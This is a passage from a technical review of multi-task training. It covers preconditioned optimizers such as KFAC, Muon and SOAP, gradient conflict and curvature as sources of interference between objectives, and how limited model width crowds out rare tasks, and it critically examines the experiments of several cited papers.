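$$\text{dist}(\Phi_{\text{new}},\Phi_*) \le \big(1-0.897\,\eta\lambda_{\min}(M_*)\big)\,\text{dist}(\Phi,\Phi_*) + C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(T/\delta)}{T N_2}\,\log\frac{d}{\delta}}$$

where $N_2$ is the number of examples per task in the gradient batch, $\sigma$ is an average noise level and $C$ is a constant. The noise now shrinks with the total number of examples, $TN_2$. The other batch only has to be large enough for the heads to be roughly right, and its size can stay fixed while the features become ever more accurate.

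Two demanding conditions remain. One is that the starting distance must be below $0.01\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}}$ divided by the condition number of the inputs (the ratio of their largest variance to their smallest), where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M_*$. In the paper's simulation this bound is less than 0.0005, yet the method converged from a large random rotation of the true features.

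The other condition, that each task have at least about $d$ examples in its gradient batch, is a more serious limitation because a task with that many examples could nearly be learned alone. With fewer examples, the sample covariance has no inverse and the correction misses some input directions. Whether an efficient algorithm can learn shared features from uneven inputs with fewer than $d$ examples per task was left open.

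### What the simulations establish

The main simulation used 50 inputs, 50 outputs, 7 shared features and 25 tasks, with 100 fresh examples per task at every step. All tasks had the same input covariance. The corrected method came close to the true features, and its error was smaller with 25 tasks than with one. The error of plain alternating descent stayed high even with 25 tasks.

These inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, although the paper calls them only mildly non-isotropic. As generated, any two inputs have a correlation of about 0.09 on average. These small positive correlations add up across 50 inputs, so the variance along the direction in which all the inputs rise together is about five and a half times the average. In the least variable direction, it is less than half the average.

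The step sizes make the result harder to interpret. The appendix lists $\eta = 7.5\times10^{-3}$ for both methods in the main comparison. For a second set of runs, with different random tasks, it lists $7.5\times10^{-3}$ for the corrected method and $7.5\times10^{-5}$, a hundredth of that, for plain descent. From the paper's description of how the heads were drawn, we can estimate that the eigenvalues of $M_*$ run from about 20 to about 90. At the larger step size, the corrected method then removes about 15% of the error in the weakest feature per step, so a tenfold reduction takes roughly 14 steps. At the smaller step size, plain descent removes about 0.15% per step even if the inputs are isotropic, so the same reduction takes about 1,500 steps.

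The larger step may not be a fair test of plain descent either. The loss is steep along the high-variance direction, and by the same rough estimate $7.5\times10^{-3}$ is near the limit beyond which plain descent overshoots and bounces. It may therefore have been bouncing at the larger step and progressing very slowly at the smaller one, and either could produce a flat error curve. I would want a sweep of step sizes and a much longer run before calling this a floor.

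In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the linear encoder in plain gradient descent with a network that had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and kept the data the same. The loss plateaued for many steps, much as in the linear case, and then fell to the optimum. The network needed almost 100 times as many steps as the corrected linear method, and therefore almost 100 times the data, because each step used fresh examples. The plateau was longer with fewer tasks.

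Another simulation involved identifying linear dynamical systems with 25 state variables from trajectories of 100 time steps, where successive inputs depend on each other. The corrected method with a single task beat plain descent with many tasks. The step sizes again differed, this time by a factor of 50 (0.1 against 0.002). The simulations are good evidence that whitening the gradient saves a great many steps, but they don't separate its effect from that of splitting the batches.

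### From feature whitening to KFAC

Even after correcting for the inputs, each step multiplies the error by about $1-\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}$, so a feature that few tasks use takes a long time to learn. Zhang and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper on layer-wise preconditioning that no fixed step size avoids this. Even with isotropic inputs and unlimited data, the distance after $K$ steps is at least $(1-4\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max})^K$ times the starting distance on some problems. De-bias and Feature-Whiten has the same limit, because its whitening does nothing when the inputs are isotropic.

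The cause is the factor $F^\top F$ in the gradient, where $F$ stacks the heads of all the tasks. Multiplying by its inverse on the left, in addition to the inverse covariance on the right, gives the update

$$\Phi' = \Phi - \eta\,(F^\top F)^{-1}\,\nabla_\Phi L\;\hat\Sigma^{-1}$$

With preconditioning, each step multiplies the leak by $1-\eta$ in every feature direction. The theorem gives a factor of $1-0.9\eta$ plus noise, and that factor doesn't depend on how unevenly the tasks use the features. For the feature that only one task in 25 uses, a tenfold reduction took 56 steps before, but with $\eta$ near 1 the new bound allows it in about one. The noise term does grow when the weakest feature is weak, because preconditioning speeds up the use of that one task's data but doesn't add more. The proof also requires a start very close to the truth and a batch of order $d$ examples.

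This update is a simple form of KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which researchers developed in 2015 to approximate the curvature of a neural network's loss with less computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries. KFAC instead uses two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the signals that come back from its outputs. Surprisingly, an analysis of feature learning leads to the same two matrices, which suggests that KFAC does something more useful than imitate a full second-order method. In the tests below, KFAC did much better than natural gradient descent, which uses the full matrix.

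Those tests used 100 inputs, 15 outputs, 8 features and batches of 1,024 examples. The input variances ranged from 1 to 100,000 along directions unrelated to the input coordinates, which made the test severe. Several methods lowered the training loss but hardly improved the features, so they did poorly on a new task that reused those features. KFAC learned the best features and had the lowest loss on the new task. With milder inputs, the other methods improved but still did worse than KFAC.

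Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, was among the methods that did worse. It divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which amounts to preconditioning with a diagonal matrix. A diagonal matrix can rescale each weight's gradient, but it can't undo correlations, because that requires combining the gradients of different weights.

Batch normalization, which standardizes a layer's inputs over each batch, let plain alternating descent reduce its training loss. In the severe setting, it did not improve the learned features. Like whitening, it makes the encoder learn the row space of $\Phi_*\Sigma^{1/2}$, but a new task whose inputs have a different covariance needs a different row space.

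In these tests every method ran at a step size of $10^{-2}$, except natural gradient descent, which ran at $10^{-4}$. Results at a single shared step size would prove little, but the appendix also reports a sweep of 13 step sizes from $10^{-6}$ to 1. Both KFAC and De-bias and Feature-Whiten found good features over a wide range of step sizes, and the other methods did so over a much narrower range. This sweep is better evidence than the 2023 comparison. However, it measured the distance after 1,000 steps, so it too shows which methods are fast but not which would eventually reach good features.

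For the nonlinear, single-task model, the paper gives the exact error in the direction learned after one step of plain gradient descent. With plentiful data, the cosine between the learned direction and the true one equals the mean input variance divided by the root mean square of the variances. If half the inputs have variance 1.5 and half have 0.5, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89. More data will not raise it, whereas a KFAC step approaches a cosine of 1. The theorem does not cover later steps of plain gradient descent, which might correct the error.

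### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP in multi-task training

Practical relatives of KFAC now compete with Adam. Like KFAC, Shampoo keeps two matrices per layer, but it builds them from the gradients. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) describes SOAP as rotating the gradient into the eigenbasis of Shampoo's matrices, applying Adam there and rotating the result back. Muon takes the running average of a layer's gradient matrix, splits it into singular directions and gives them all the same strength. In a 2024 benchmark competition, a Shampoo entry reached lower held-out error than Adam and its variants with the same amount of compute.

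Equalizing the singular directions of an update, as Muon does, should help weak tasks. Suppose the strong task's gradient has size 10 along one direction and the weak task's has size 1 along another. To first order, a plain gradient step on the summed loss lowers the two losses in the ratio 100 to 1, while a Muon step lowers them in the ratio 10 to 1. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*. They assume that neither task's gradient opposes any direction in the update, so the result covers gradient imbalance but not conflict.

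They then trained a vision network to label street scenes and estimate depth, using four algorithms for combining the tasks' gradients. The figures are average percentage changes in performance relative to a separate model for each task, with positive numbers meaning worse performance.

| Algorithm for combining gradients | Adam | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 7.3 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| CAGrad | 12.4 | 10.6 | −2.4 |
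| Nash-MTL | 24.9 | 23.4 | −4.2 |
| FairGrad | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Muon did clearly better with CAGrad and Nash-MTL, but the differences for MGDA and FairGrad are within the variation between three random seeds. The gain for Nash-MTL may be inflated, because the paper's main results list the same algorithm at 6.8 on this benchmark, not 24.9. Muon's −4.2 is still a sizeable improvement over 6.8.

Muon also depends heavily on averaging its gradients over time. It raises every singular direction to the same strength, including the noisy ones. With the averaging turned off, its performance fell by 33% to 121%, while Adam's results stayed 2% to 21% worse than separate models. On a benchmark of 11 molecular properties, the Muon variant that Zhou and colleagues propose was 73% worse than separate models, compared with 58% for FairGrad.

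*MOON* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds the choice of task weights into a Muon-like update. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues report 49.9% on the molecular benchmark, an improvement on the 57.3% of their best baseline. The method is guaranteed only to converge to a Pareto stationary point. The baselines in the main comparison did not use Muon, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the weighting. They also note that Muon on a plain weighted sum is already competitive.

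Evidence on SOAP comes mostly from scientific computing and compression. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) compares SOAP with Adam on the trade-off between file size and image quality. SOAP's updates for the two objectives pointed largely the same way, while Adam's opposed each other. In *Einstein Fields* (2025), on neural networks for general relativity, Adam had about twice SOAP's alignment score, yet SOAP reached a training loss 100 times lower. Agreement between objectives therefore can't be the whole reason for SOAP's advantage, and faster progress along badly scaled directions seems at least as likely an explanation.

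SOAP can be combined with other corrections. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) trained networks to satisfy physical equations and found that explicitly aligning the final update with the tasks' gradients improved SOAP further. *PINND* (2026) used SOAP for equations that describe semiconductors and rescaled each equation's error to at most 1, so that none dominated the sum.

These results carry over to language models only partly. Engineers use Muon to pretrain large language models, but on a single summed loss, and a lower total is weak evidence that performance improved on a rare domain or a safety objective. The multi-task tests involved vision networks, molecules and physical equations. Tuning also matters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) derives that SOAP's learning rate should scale with the square root of the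 ratio of a layer's output width to its input width, so a learning rate that works well for a small model may work poorly for a larger one.

These optimizers also differ from the theory. De-bias and Feature-Whiten divides out each task's own covariance before averaging, while Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use only the combined gradient, so at best they correct for the average covariance of all the data. If program code and conversation produce internal features with very different correlations, part of the unwanted term remains.

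Preconditioning does not change where the gradient of a weighted sum is zero, because an invertible matrix times a nonzero gradient is still nonzero. In the toy model with fixed heads and equal weights, a better optimizer reaches $w=0$ sooner, but both tasks still have a loss of 1 there.

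## How an update for one objective harms another

A step that lowers the total loss can still raise the loss of one objective. Suppose training moves the shared parameters by $-\eta g$, where $g$ may combine the gradients of several objectives. To second order, the loss of objective $j$ changes by

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\,\langle g_j, g\rangle + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g^\top H_j\, g$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient of $L_j$ and $H_j$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the change expected from the slope at the starting point. The second term accounts for the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves upward, this term increases $L_j$ whichever way the step points.

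With two equally weighted objectives, $g = g_i + g_j$, and the inner product is $\|g_j\|^2 + \|g_i\|\|g_j\|\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. Objective $j$ always gains something from its own gradient, so to first order it loses ground only if

$$\cos\phi < -\frac{\|g_j\|}{\|g_i\|}$$

If the two gradients are equally long, both losses still fall unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, though any conflict slows the decrease. If $g_i$ is ten times as long as $g_j$, a cosine slightly below $-0.1$ is enough to increase $L_j$.

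Curvature can make an update harm an objective even when their gradients don't conflict. Suppose $g$ and $g_j$ both have length 1 and point the same way, so their inner product is 1, and the curvature term $g^\top H_j g$ is 50. A step of $\eta=0.1$ then changes $L_j$ by $-0.1+0.25=+0.15$, because the step crosses the bottom of a narrow valley and climbs the other side. Any step below 0.04 would have lowered the loss, and 0.02 would have been best. An engineer training on this objective alone would reduce the learning rate. But another objective with the same slope and a curvature of 1 would do best with a step of 1, fifty times as long, and the two have to share one learning rate.

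Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflicting gradients seriously impede training when they also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high. They argued that conflict alone is harmless, because the averaged gradient still gives a downhill direction on the total loss. But when one gradient dominates and the curvature is high, the slope overestimates how much the dominant task will improve and underestimates how much the other will worsen. In their example, two tasks have losses shaped like deep, curved valleys, and Adam stalls at a point where all three conditions hold. Their method removes the conflicting part of each gradient, and a family of algorithms has followed it.

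### How often unrelated gradients conflict

Researchers usually measure conflict by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, and many report a conflict rate, the share of comparisons in which the cosine is negative. This rate means little without a baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction in $P$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{P}$. For 100 million parameters, the standard deviation is 0.0001, and the cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative. Two unrelated objectives will therefore conflict in about half of comparisons, but only very slightly.

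Real gradients don't spread evenly over all the parameters, so cosines that arise by chance can be much larger than this, especially in small models. For one set of neurons, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that the gradient from unrelated text had an average cosine of 0.10 with a task's gradient in a 20-million-parameter model, and almost exactly zero in a billion-parameter model.

In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict between gradients from SFT and from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, over 100 steps of joint training. The conflict ratio averaged 0.505 and stayed between 0.499 and 0.513, close to the one half that unrelated gradients would give, although they interpret it as evidence of a persistent directional conflict. They also compared two publicly released versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with each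 method, and found that 44.91% of the parameters had moved in opposite directions. That is fewer than chance would produce, so the two changes agree slightly.

Discarding all but the largest tenth of the SFT changes cut the share of opposite signs, counted over the largest reinforcement learning changes, from 48.33% to 7.1%. Most of that fall is arithmetic and doesn't show reduced interference, since a change set to zero has no sign and can't count as opposite. Keeping a random tenth would lower the share to about 5%. The merged model's average score is a more realistic measure of what pruning gained. It rose from 47.8 to 48.7 when Yuan and colleagues pruned both sets of changes and added them with fixed weights. The difference in size looks like the bigger obstacle. The SFT change was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement learning change, so a plain sum of the two is mostly SFT.

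A more useful baseline is the conflict between separate batches of the same task. *MorphAct* (2026), a study of robot control, compares this with the conflict between batches of different tasks. Only conflict above the same-task level can be attributed to the difference between the tasks. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which trains agents to play open-world games, takes the average cosine between batches of the same training regime and subtracts the average cosine between regimes. This gap narrowed by only about 0.016 over 30,000 steps. Because the gap stays positive when the regimes really differ, it distinguishes a mismatch between objectives from the noise of small batches, which a conflict rate cannot do.

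Two related objectives can have gradients with a cosine near zero because batch noise lowers the measured value. Suppose two batches give noisy estimates of the same gradient, and the noise in each has four times the squared length of the gradient. Their cosine will be about $1/(1+4)=0.2$. The cosine between random directions in 100 million dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so 0.2 is 2,000 standard deviations from zero. Simulations in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) confirm that a shared direction persists in high dimensions, where independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal.

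### Do the tasks have to share examples?

Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* that gradient conflict reveals how tasks are related if and only if the tasks share training examples. Objectives in a language model rarely use the same data, so if they are right, comparing the gradients of these objectives usually cannot show how they are related.

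One study, mainly of molecules, treated each measured property as a task and compared the cosine between two tasks' gradients with the correlation between their measured values. On a dataset of 27 side effects, in which all 1,427 compounds have a label for every side effect, these two measures had a correlation of 0.94. When the compounds were split so that the tasks had fewer in common, this correlation was below 0.25 for tasks that shared less than 30% of their compounds and above 0.65 for those that shared more than 40%.

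Gradients from separate examples can carry information about how two tasks are related. The "only if" rests on a proposition that they cannot, because they are independent once the parameters are given. That independence applies to the sampling noise, but not to the gradients' average values. For example, suppose a model predicts $wx$ and starts at $w=0$. The correct answer is $x$ for task A and either $x$ or $-x$ for task B. With squared error, A's gradient is $-2$ times the average of $x^2$ over its own examples, and B's is $-2$ or $+2$ times the average over different examples. The product of the two gradients is therefore positive if the tasks agree and negative if they oppose each other, even though the tasks share no examples.

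Zhang and Cheng's own data also fit poorly with the claim. Across 21 tasks on the binding of drugs to kinases (a family of enzymes), average overlap was about 20%, yet gradients and measurements agreed at 0.67. They answer that overlap ranged from 5% to 60% and that the high-overlap pairs produced the agreement. They may well be right, but they also attribute half of the decline in the splitting experiment to the reference measure, the correlation between measured values, which is calculated from the shared compounds and gets noisier as these become scarce. The 30% threshold therefore depends partly on that measure and dataset, and there is little reason to expect the same figure in a language model.

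Overlap between tasks doesn't guarantee conflict either, as the toy model with one shared parameter $w$ shows. Both of its tasks use the same single input, so they overlap completely. At $w=0.5$ with both heads at 1, the gradients on $w$ are $-1$ and $3$, so they conflict. If task B's head is changed to $-1$ while the tasks themselves stay the same, both gradients are $-1$ and the conflict disappears.

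A weaker warning is still sensible. If two tasks use different data, the cosine between their gradients reflects both how the tasks are related and how their inputs differ. This matters to a chemist who wants to know whether two side effects have a common mechanism. It matters much less for predicting harm, because the inner product in the expansion already uses the data on which each objective is measured. For example, a mathematics objective and a chat objective almost never share a prompt, but the inner product of their gradients still predicts, to first order, how a step on one changes the other.

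### Conflict is a poor guide to the final result

For pairs of molecular tasks, Zhang and Cheng found that gradient similarity predicted fairly well whether joint training would beat separate training, with a correlation of 0.71. But once the set of tasks is chosen, the evidence suggests that less conflict during training does not reliably lead to a better model. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients in each epoch and found that the count did not track performance well.

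Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*. They trained a small network to draw coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about such grids, with both tasks sharing every parameter. Their main set of 63 runs varied the method of combining gradients, the data mixture and the random seed. None of the overall measures of conflict, taken a quarter of the way through training, clearly correlated with the final score. They also removed increasing amounts of the conflicting component from one task's gradient, which reduced conflict as intended but didn't change the trade-off between the two tasks.

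The averages by method also show that less conflict doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy. MGDA had the least conflict, with opposed gradients in 21% of parameter groups, and models trained with it answered 39% of the questions correctly. With CAGrad, gradients were opposed in 71% of groups and models answered 64% correctly, about the same as with a plain sum. These were runs of 900 steps on a laptop, so they can't rule out that conflict matters in a large model. But anyone who reports a lower conflict rate as an achievement in itself now needs to show that it helps.

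### Large gradients and small gains

Gradient size distinguishes tasks more reliably than gradient direction does, at least in vision. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of different tasks on one image with the gradients of one task on different images. The directions varied about as much in both cases, but the sizes varied more between tasks. They call the comparison coarse because one case varies the task and the other varies the image.

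Some of the difference in gradient size comes from the choice of units. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies an absolute-error loss, and its gradient, by 100. Adam corrects for this only in the heads. Multiplying one task's loss by $\alpha$ multiplies both the average gradient in that task's head and the root-mean-square gradient by which Adam divides it, so $\alpha$ cancels. In the shared parameters, Adam receives only the sum of the tasks' gradients, and a task with an inflated loss still dominates that sum.

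In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) looked for the same imbalance in language models. They used GRPO to train two Qwen models and a Llama model, ranging from 3 to 7 billion parameters. One task mixture contained programming, a number puzzle, mathematics and financial questions. The other contained three mathematics datasets, from simple arithmetic to competition problems. They sampled prompts from each task in a mixture with equal probability.

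Noise makes a gradient look larger than it is. The squared length of a batch gradient is on average $\|g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/B$, where $g$ is the true gradient, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of one example's gradient, and $B$ is the batch size. If the true squared length is 1 and the total variance is 12,800, the measured squared length for a batch of 128 averages 101. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in two and took the inner product of the halves' gradients. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, this inner product is on average $\|g\|^2$. To save computation, they measured only the last attention block and used it as a proxy for the whole model.

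The squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. Within the mathematical mixture, it was up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the harder datasets. The larger gradients did not bring larger gains. Programming had one of the smallest increases in reward, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training, when there was little left to learn.

They also sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, which should help if a large gradient means the model has a lot to learn from that task. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

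| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient size | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, though in some only slightly. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.5 points on programming and lost 6 on the number puzzle. So gradient size is a bad guide to what a model should train on. This experiment doesn't show whether shrinking the large gradients would help.

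Differences in average reward, prompt length or advantage size did not explain why some tasks had larger gradients than others. Curvature offers a partial explanation. For a loss of $\frac12kx^2$, the squared gradient is $k^2x^2$, which is $2k$ times the remaining loss. Within one task, a larger gradient therefore means more left to gain. But a task with 15 times the curvature of another has 15 times the squared gradient for the same remaining loss, so it gets a longer step even though its higher curvature calls for a shorter one.

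A large gradient can also hurt an objective to which it is perfectly orthogonal. Suppose $g_i$ and $g_j$ are at right angles and $L_j$ has curvature $\kappa$ in every direction. Then

$$\Delta L_j = -\eta\|g_j\|^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\kappa\big(\|g_j\|^2+\|g_i\|^2\big)$$

When the cosine between the gradients is zero, objective $j$ improves only if $\eta$ is below $2/\big(\kappa(1+R)\big)$, where $R$ is the ratio of the squared gradient lengths. With $R=33$, the largest step size that does not harm objective $j$ is 1/34 of what it would be if objective $j$ trained alone.

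### Harm through curvature

Curvature matters most for an objective that the model has already learned. Near the minimum of $L_j$, its gradient is almost zero, so the first-order term is negligible and nearly all the damage from further training must come from the second-order term. The measured gradient cosine is least informative here, because the direction of a nearly zero gradient is mostly noise.

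Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, apply this reasoning to a whole stage of training. If learning domain B displaces the parameters by $\delta$, the loss on an earlier domain A changes by exactly

$$g_A^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\bar H_A\,\delta$$

where $\bar H_A$ is a weighted average of the Hessian along the straight line from the old parameters to the new. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9 after question answering and to 57.7 after creative writing. In a separate run on all four domains together, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero from beginning to end.

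Ding and colleagues then selected the part of the question-answering update that looked most harmful, judging by which units both domains used, how much those units had changed and in which direction. At the end of mathematics training, the curvature of the mathematics loss in that direction was 4.5 to 7.4 times that in comparable random directions. Reversing the selected changes, in roughly a tenth of the network, recovered 57% of the mathematics accuracy lost during question-answering training. This is good evidence that the harm lies in a few sensitive directions, but weaker evidence that curvature caused it. The curvature in the selected direction had turned negative by the end of the question-answering stage, and the researchers did not measure the path average that appears in the formula.

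In their joint run, the two domains' gradients also consistently opposed each other in some attention and feed-forward modules and agreed in others. The full cosine hides this because the contributions cancel in the total. For a plain gradient step, they do cancel, since the first-order term depends only on the total. But Adam rescales each parameter separately, so the contributions may not cancel in the step it takes. The relevant inner product is therefore between $g_j$ and the actual change in the parameters.

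*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of consecutive updates, shows how badly the usual measurement can perform. The team first trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, on each of four domains separately and on all four together. The jointly trained model did clearly worse than the separately trained ones in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in programming. Part of such a gap can come from less training on each domain, because a joint run divides every batch among the four.

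To isolate interference, one experiment took a training step on two mathematics prompts, then one on two chat prompts, and measured how much the chat step raised the loss on answers to other mathematics problems. It used only the last block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the parameters. The chat step could do substantial damage even when the mathematics and chat gradients were aligned, as they were in nine of 16 replicates. Across the 32 replicates described in the paper's appendix, the correlation between gradient conflict and damage was $-0.19$, with an interval that includes zero. Damage correlated more strongly, at 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69), with how far the chat step raised the probability of words that the mathematics step had just made less likely.

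Curvature could explain the cases where the gradients were aligned but the update still did damage, as in the example with a curvature of 50, but the design allows other explanations. Lin and colleagues compared both gradients at the starting parameters, whereas the chat step began after the mathematics step. They also measured damage as a change in the probability of fixed, previously sampled answers, some of which may be wrong, while the mathematics gradient is based on reward. The changes in probability and reward can therefore have opposite signs, even if every loss is linear.

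In a direct test of curvature, a score built from an estimated Hessian did no better than guessing at predicting which words in the chat answers would rebound in the chat step after becoming less likely in the mathematics step. It reached 0.498 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking the words by how much their probability had just fallen reached 0.567, which isn't much better than guessing. On three of the eight seeds, replacing the raw gradient with the optimizer's actual step raised the Hessian score from 0.508 to 0.549, as one would expect if Adam's rescaling matters.

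The paper's remedy, OSOL, builds on the reversal measure. At each step, one domain leads and gets a larger weight. The algorithm compares the current model with the previous step's model to find the words in the leading domain's answers that have just become less likely. It then subtracts a little from those words' advantage, so that the new step is less likely to push them back up. The penalty is largest for the words whose probability fell most.

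On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, OSOL averaged 0.482 over four domains, compared with 0.430 for ordinary GRPO and 0.456 for the best competing method, which adjusts conflicting gradients module by module. But the model's instruction-following score fell from 0.210 before any of this training to 0.193. On an 8-billion-parameter model, OSOL scored 0.3735, barely above the 0.3700 for GRPO with a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

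Experiments on the smaller model also tested the parts of the method separately. Rotating the lead without penalizing reversals gave 0.3600, so the penalty added 0.0135. Assigning the penalties at random cut the average to 0.1838, below the untrained model's 0.2241. The penalties vary only 3% as much as the advantages they modify, so such a large drop suggests that these runs were unstable. The 0.0135 gain may therefore be only variation between runs.

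## Competition for limited capacity and the effect of model size

Objectives can also harm each other when the shared representation has too little room for all of them. The convergence theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the encoder has as many features as the tasks use. An encoder with fewer features has to leave some out, and the weights in the training loss determine which. The model may then fail to learn a rare task that it could easily learn if trained on that task alone.

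### Which features a narrow encoder keeps

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues study this competition in a linear model much like the one in the convergence theorems. The inputs are isotropic, the answers are noiseless and every task has its own head, but no two tasks share features. Task $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the examples. Its $j$-th feature has a strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, the amount by which the task's squared error rises if the feature is missing. The encoder has room for $N$ features.

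With the best possible heads, a task's loss is the total strength of its missing features, so the training loss is

$$L = \sum_k \pi_k \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} \lambda_{k,j}$$

Keeping a feature lowers this total by $\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$. The best encoder therefore keeps the $N$ features with the largest products of frequency and strength.

Suppose a common task supplies 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and both have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Multiplying share by strength gives 0.95, 0.2375, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038 for the common task's first five features. The rare task's first two features have products of 0.05 and 0.0125, so they enter at widths 5 and 10.

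At width 4, the common task takes all the room. Its loss is 0.22, while the rare task's loss is 1.64, the same as if the model had learned nothing about it. Trained on the rare task alone, the same encoder would reach 0.22. Giving up the common task's fourth feature for the rare task's first would lower the rare loss to 0.64 and raise the common loss only to 0.28. Many users would welcome that exchange, but it raises the weighted total by 0.009, so training does not make it. (When the width is below the number of tasks, the trade-off curve can also take a shape that puts some compromises out of reach of any fixed weights.)

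At width 4, the model represents the rare task's first feature once that task makes up more than 1/17 (about 5.9%) of the data. Raising the task's share from 5% to 6% therefore helps it as much as increasing the width to 5 would.

Complexity puts a task at a disadvantage just as rarity does, because a task that spreads its strength over many weak features has small products. When Huang and colleagues gave their simulated tasks different complexities, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but the product still did.

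Most of their simulations had 32 tasks. With one feature per task, an encoder of width $N$ learned almost exactly the $N$ most frequent tasks. In the version with several features per task, they extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million. Tasks that had not been learned by 100,000 steps showed no sign of improving by a million, at any of six widths from 8 to 256. Width sets an error floor here that longer training would not lower.

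### Update and forget

A narrow model learns something from each rare example but loses it before the next one arrives. In the simplest case, the encoder can represent only one feature, and a common task and a rare task need orthogonal directions. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the encoder's direction and the one the common task needs. The common task's loss is $\sin^2\theta$ and the rare task's is $\cos^2\theta$. For small $\theta$ and learning rate $\eta$, a gradient step on the common task multiplies $\theta$ by about $1-2\eta$, and a step on the rare task multiplies it by about $1+2\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$, a cycle of 19 common steps and one rare step shrinks $\theta$ to about 70% of its starting value, so the common steps more than undo the rare task's progress.

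With room for two features, each task can have its own. For widths in between, the outcome depends on the weakest feature that the common tasks occupy. Suppose they fill the encoder, and let $\mu_N$ be the smallest of the products they have kept. Turning that feature toward a rare one by an angle $\theta$ changes the total loss by

$$\Delta L = (\mu_N - \pi_r\lambda_r)\,\sin^2\theta$$

where $\pi_r\lambda_r$ is the rare feature's product. If $\mu_N$ is larger, the loss rises and later updates turn the feature back. If it is smaller, the loss falls and the rare feature takes over the place. The critical width is the smallest $N$ at which $\mu_N$ drops to $\pi_r\lambda_r$ or below. In the example this happens at 5, because the common task's fourth product is 0.059 and its fifth is 0.038.

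The same quantity determines how fast the rare feature is forgotten. Between rare examples, the common task's updates multiply a small $\theta$ by about $1-2\eta\mu_N$ per step on average. With $\eta=0.1$, twenty steps erase 98.5% of the rare feature at width 1, where $\mu_N$ is 0.95, and 14% at width 5.

A further theorem in the paper bounds how strongly the common tasks can push on the encoder at all. If $\delta$ is the sum of the products of the common features still missing and $\lambda_1$ is the largest product of any common feature, the common tasks' gradient has size at most

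$$2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta}$$

A task moves the encoder only through signal that the encoder has yet to capture. Once a wide model has learned nearly everything in the common tasks, their updates become weak and barely change the rest of the encoder. The bound is loose in narrow models, because the common tasks' gradient is exactly zero at their own best solution, however much signal the encoder still lacks. Interference in these models starts when a rare example moves the encoder away from that solution, and $\mu_N$ measures how strongly the common tasks pull it back.

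To test retention separately from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, keeping the total number of rare examples the same. Longer gaps weakened learning at every width, but much more in narrow models. Narrow models improved slightly after each batch and fell back to near zero by the next, while wide models retained some of what they had learned and improved further.

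### Rare tasks in language models

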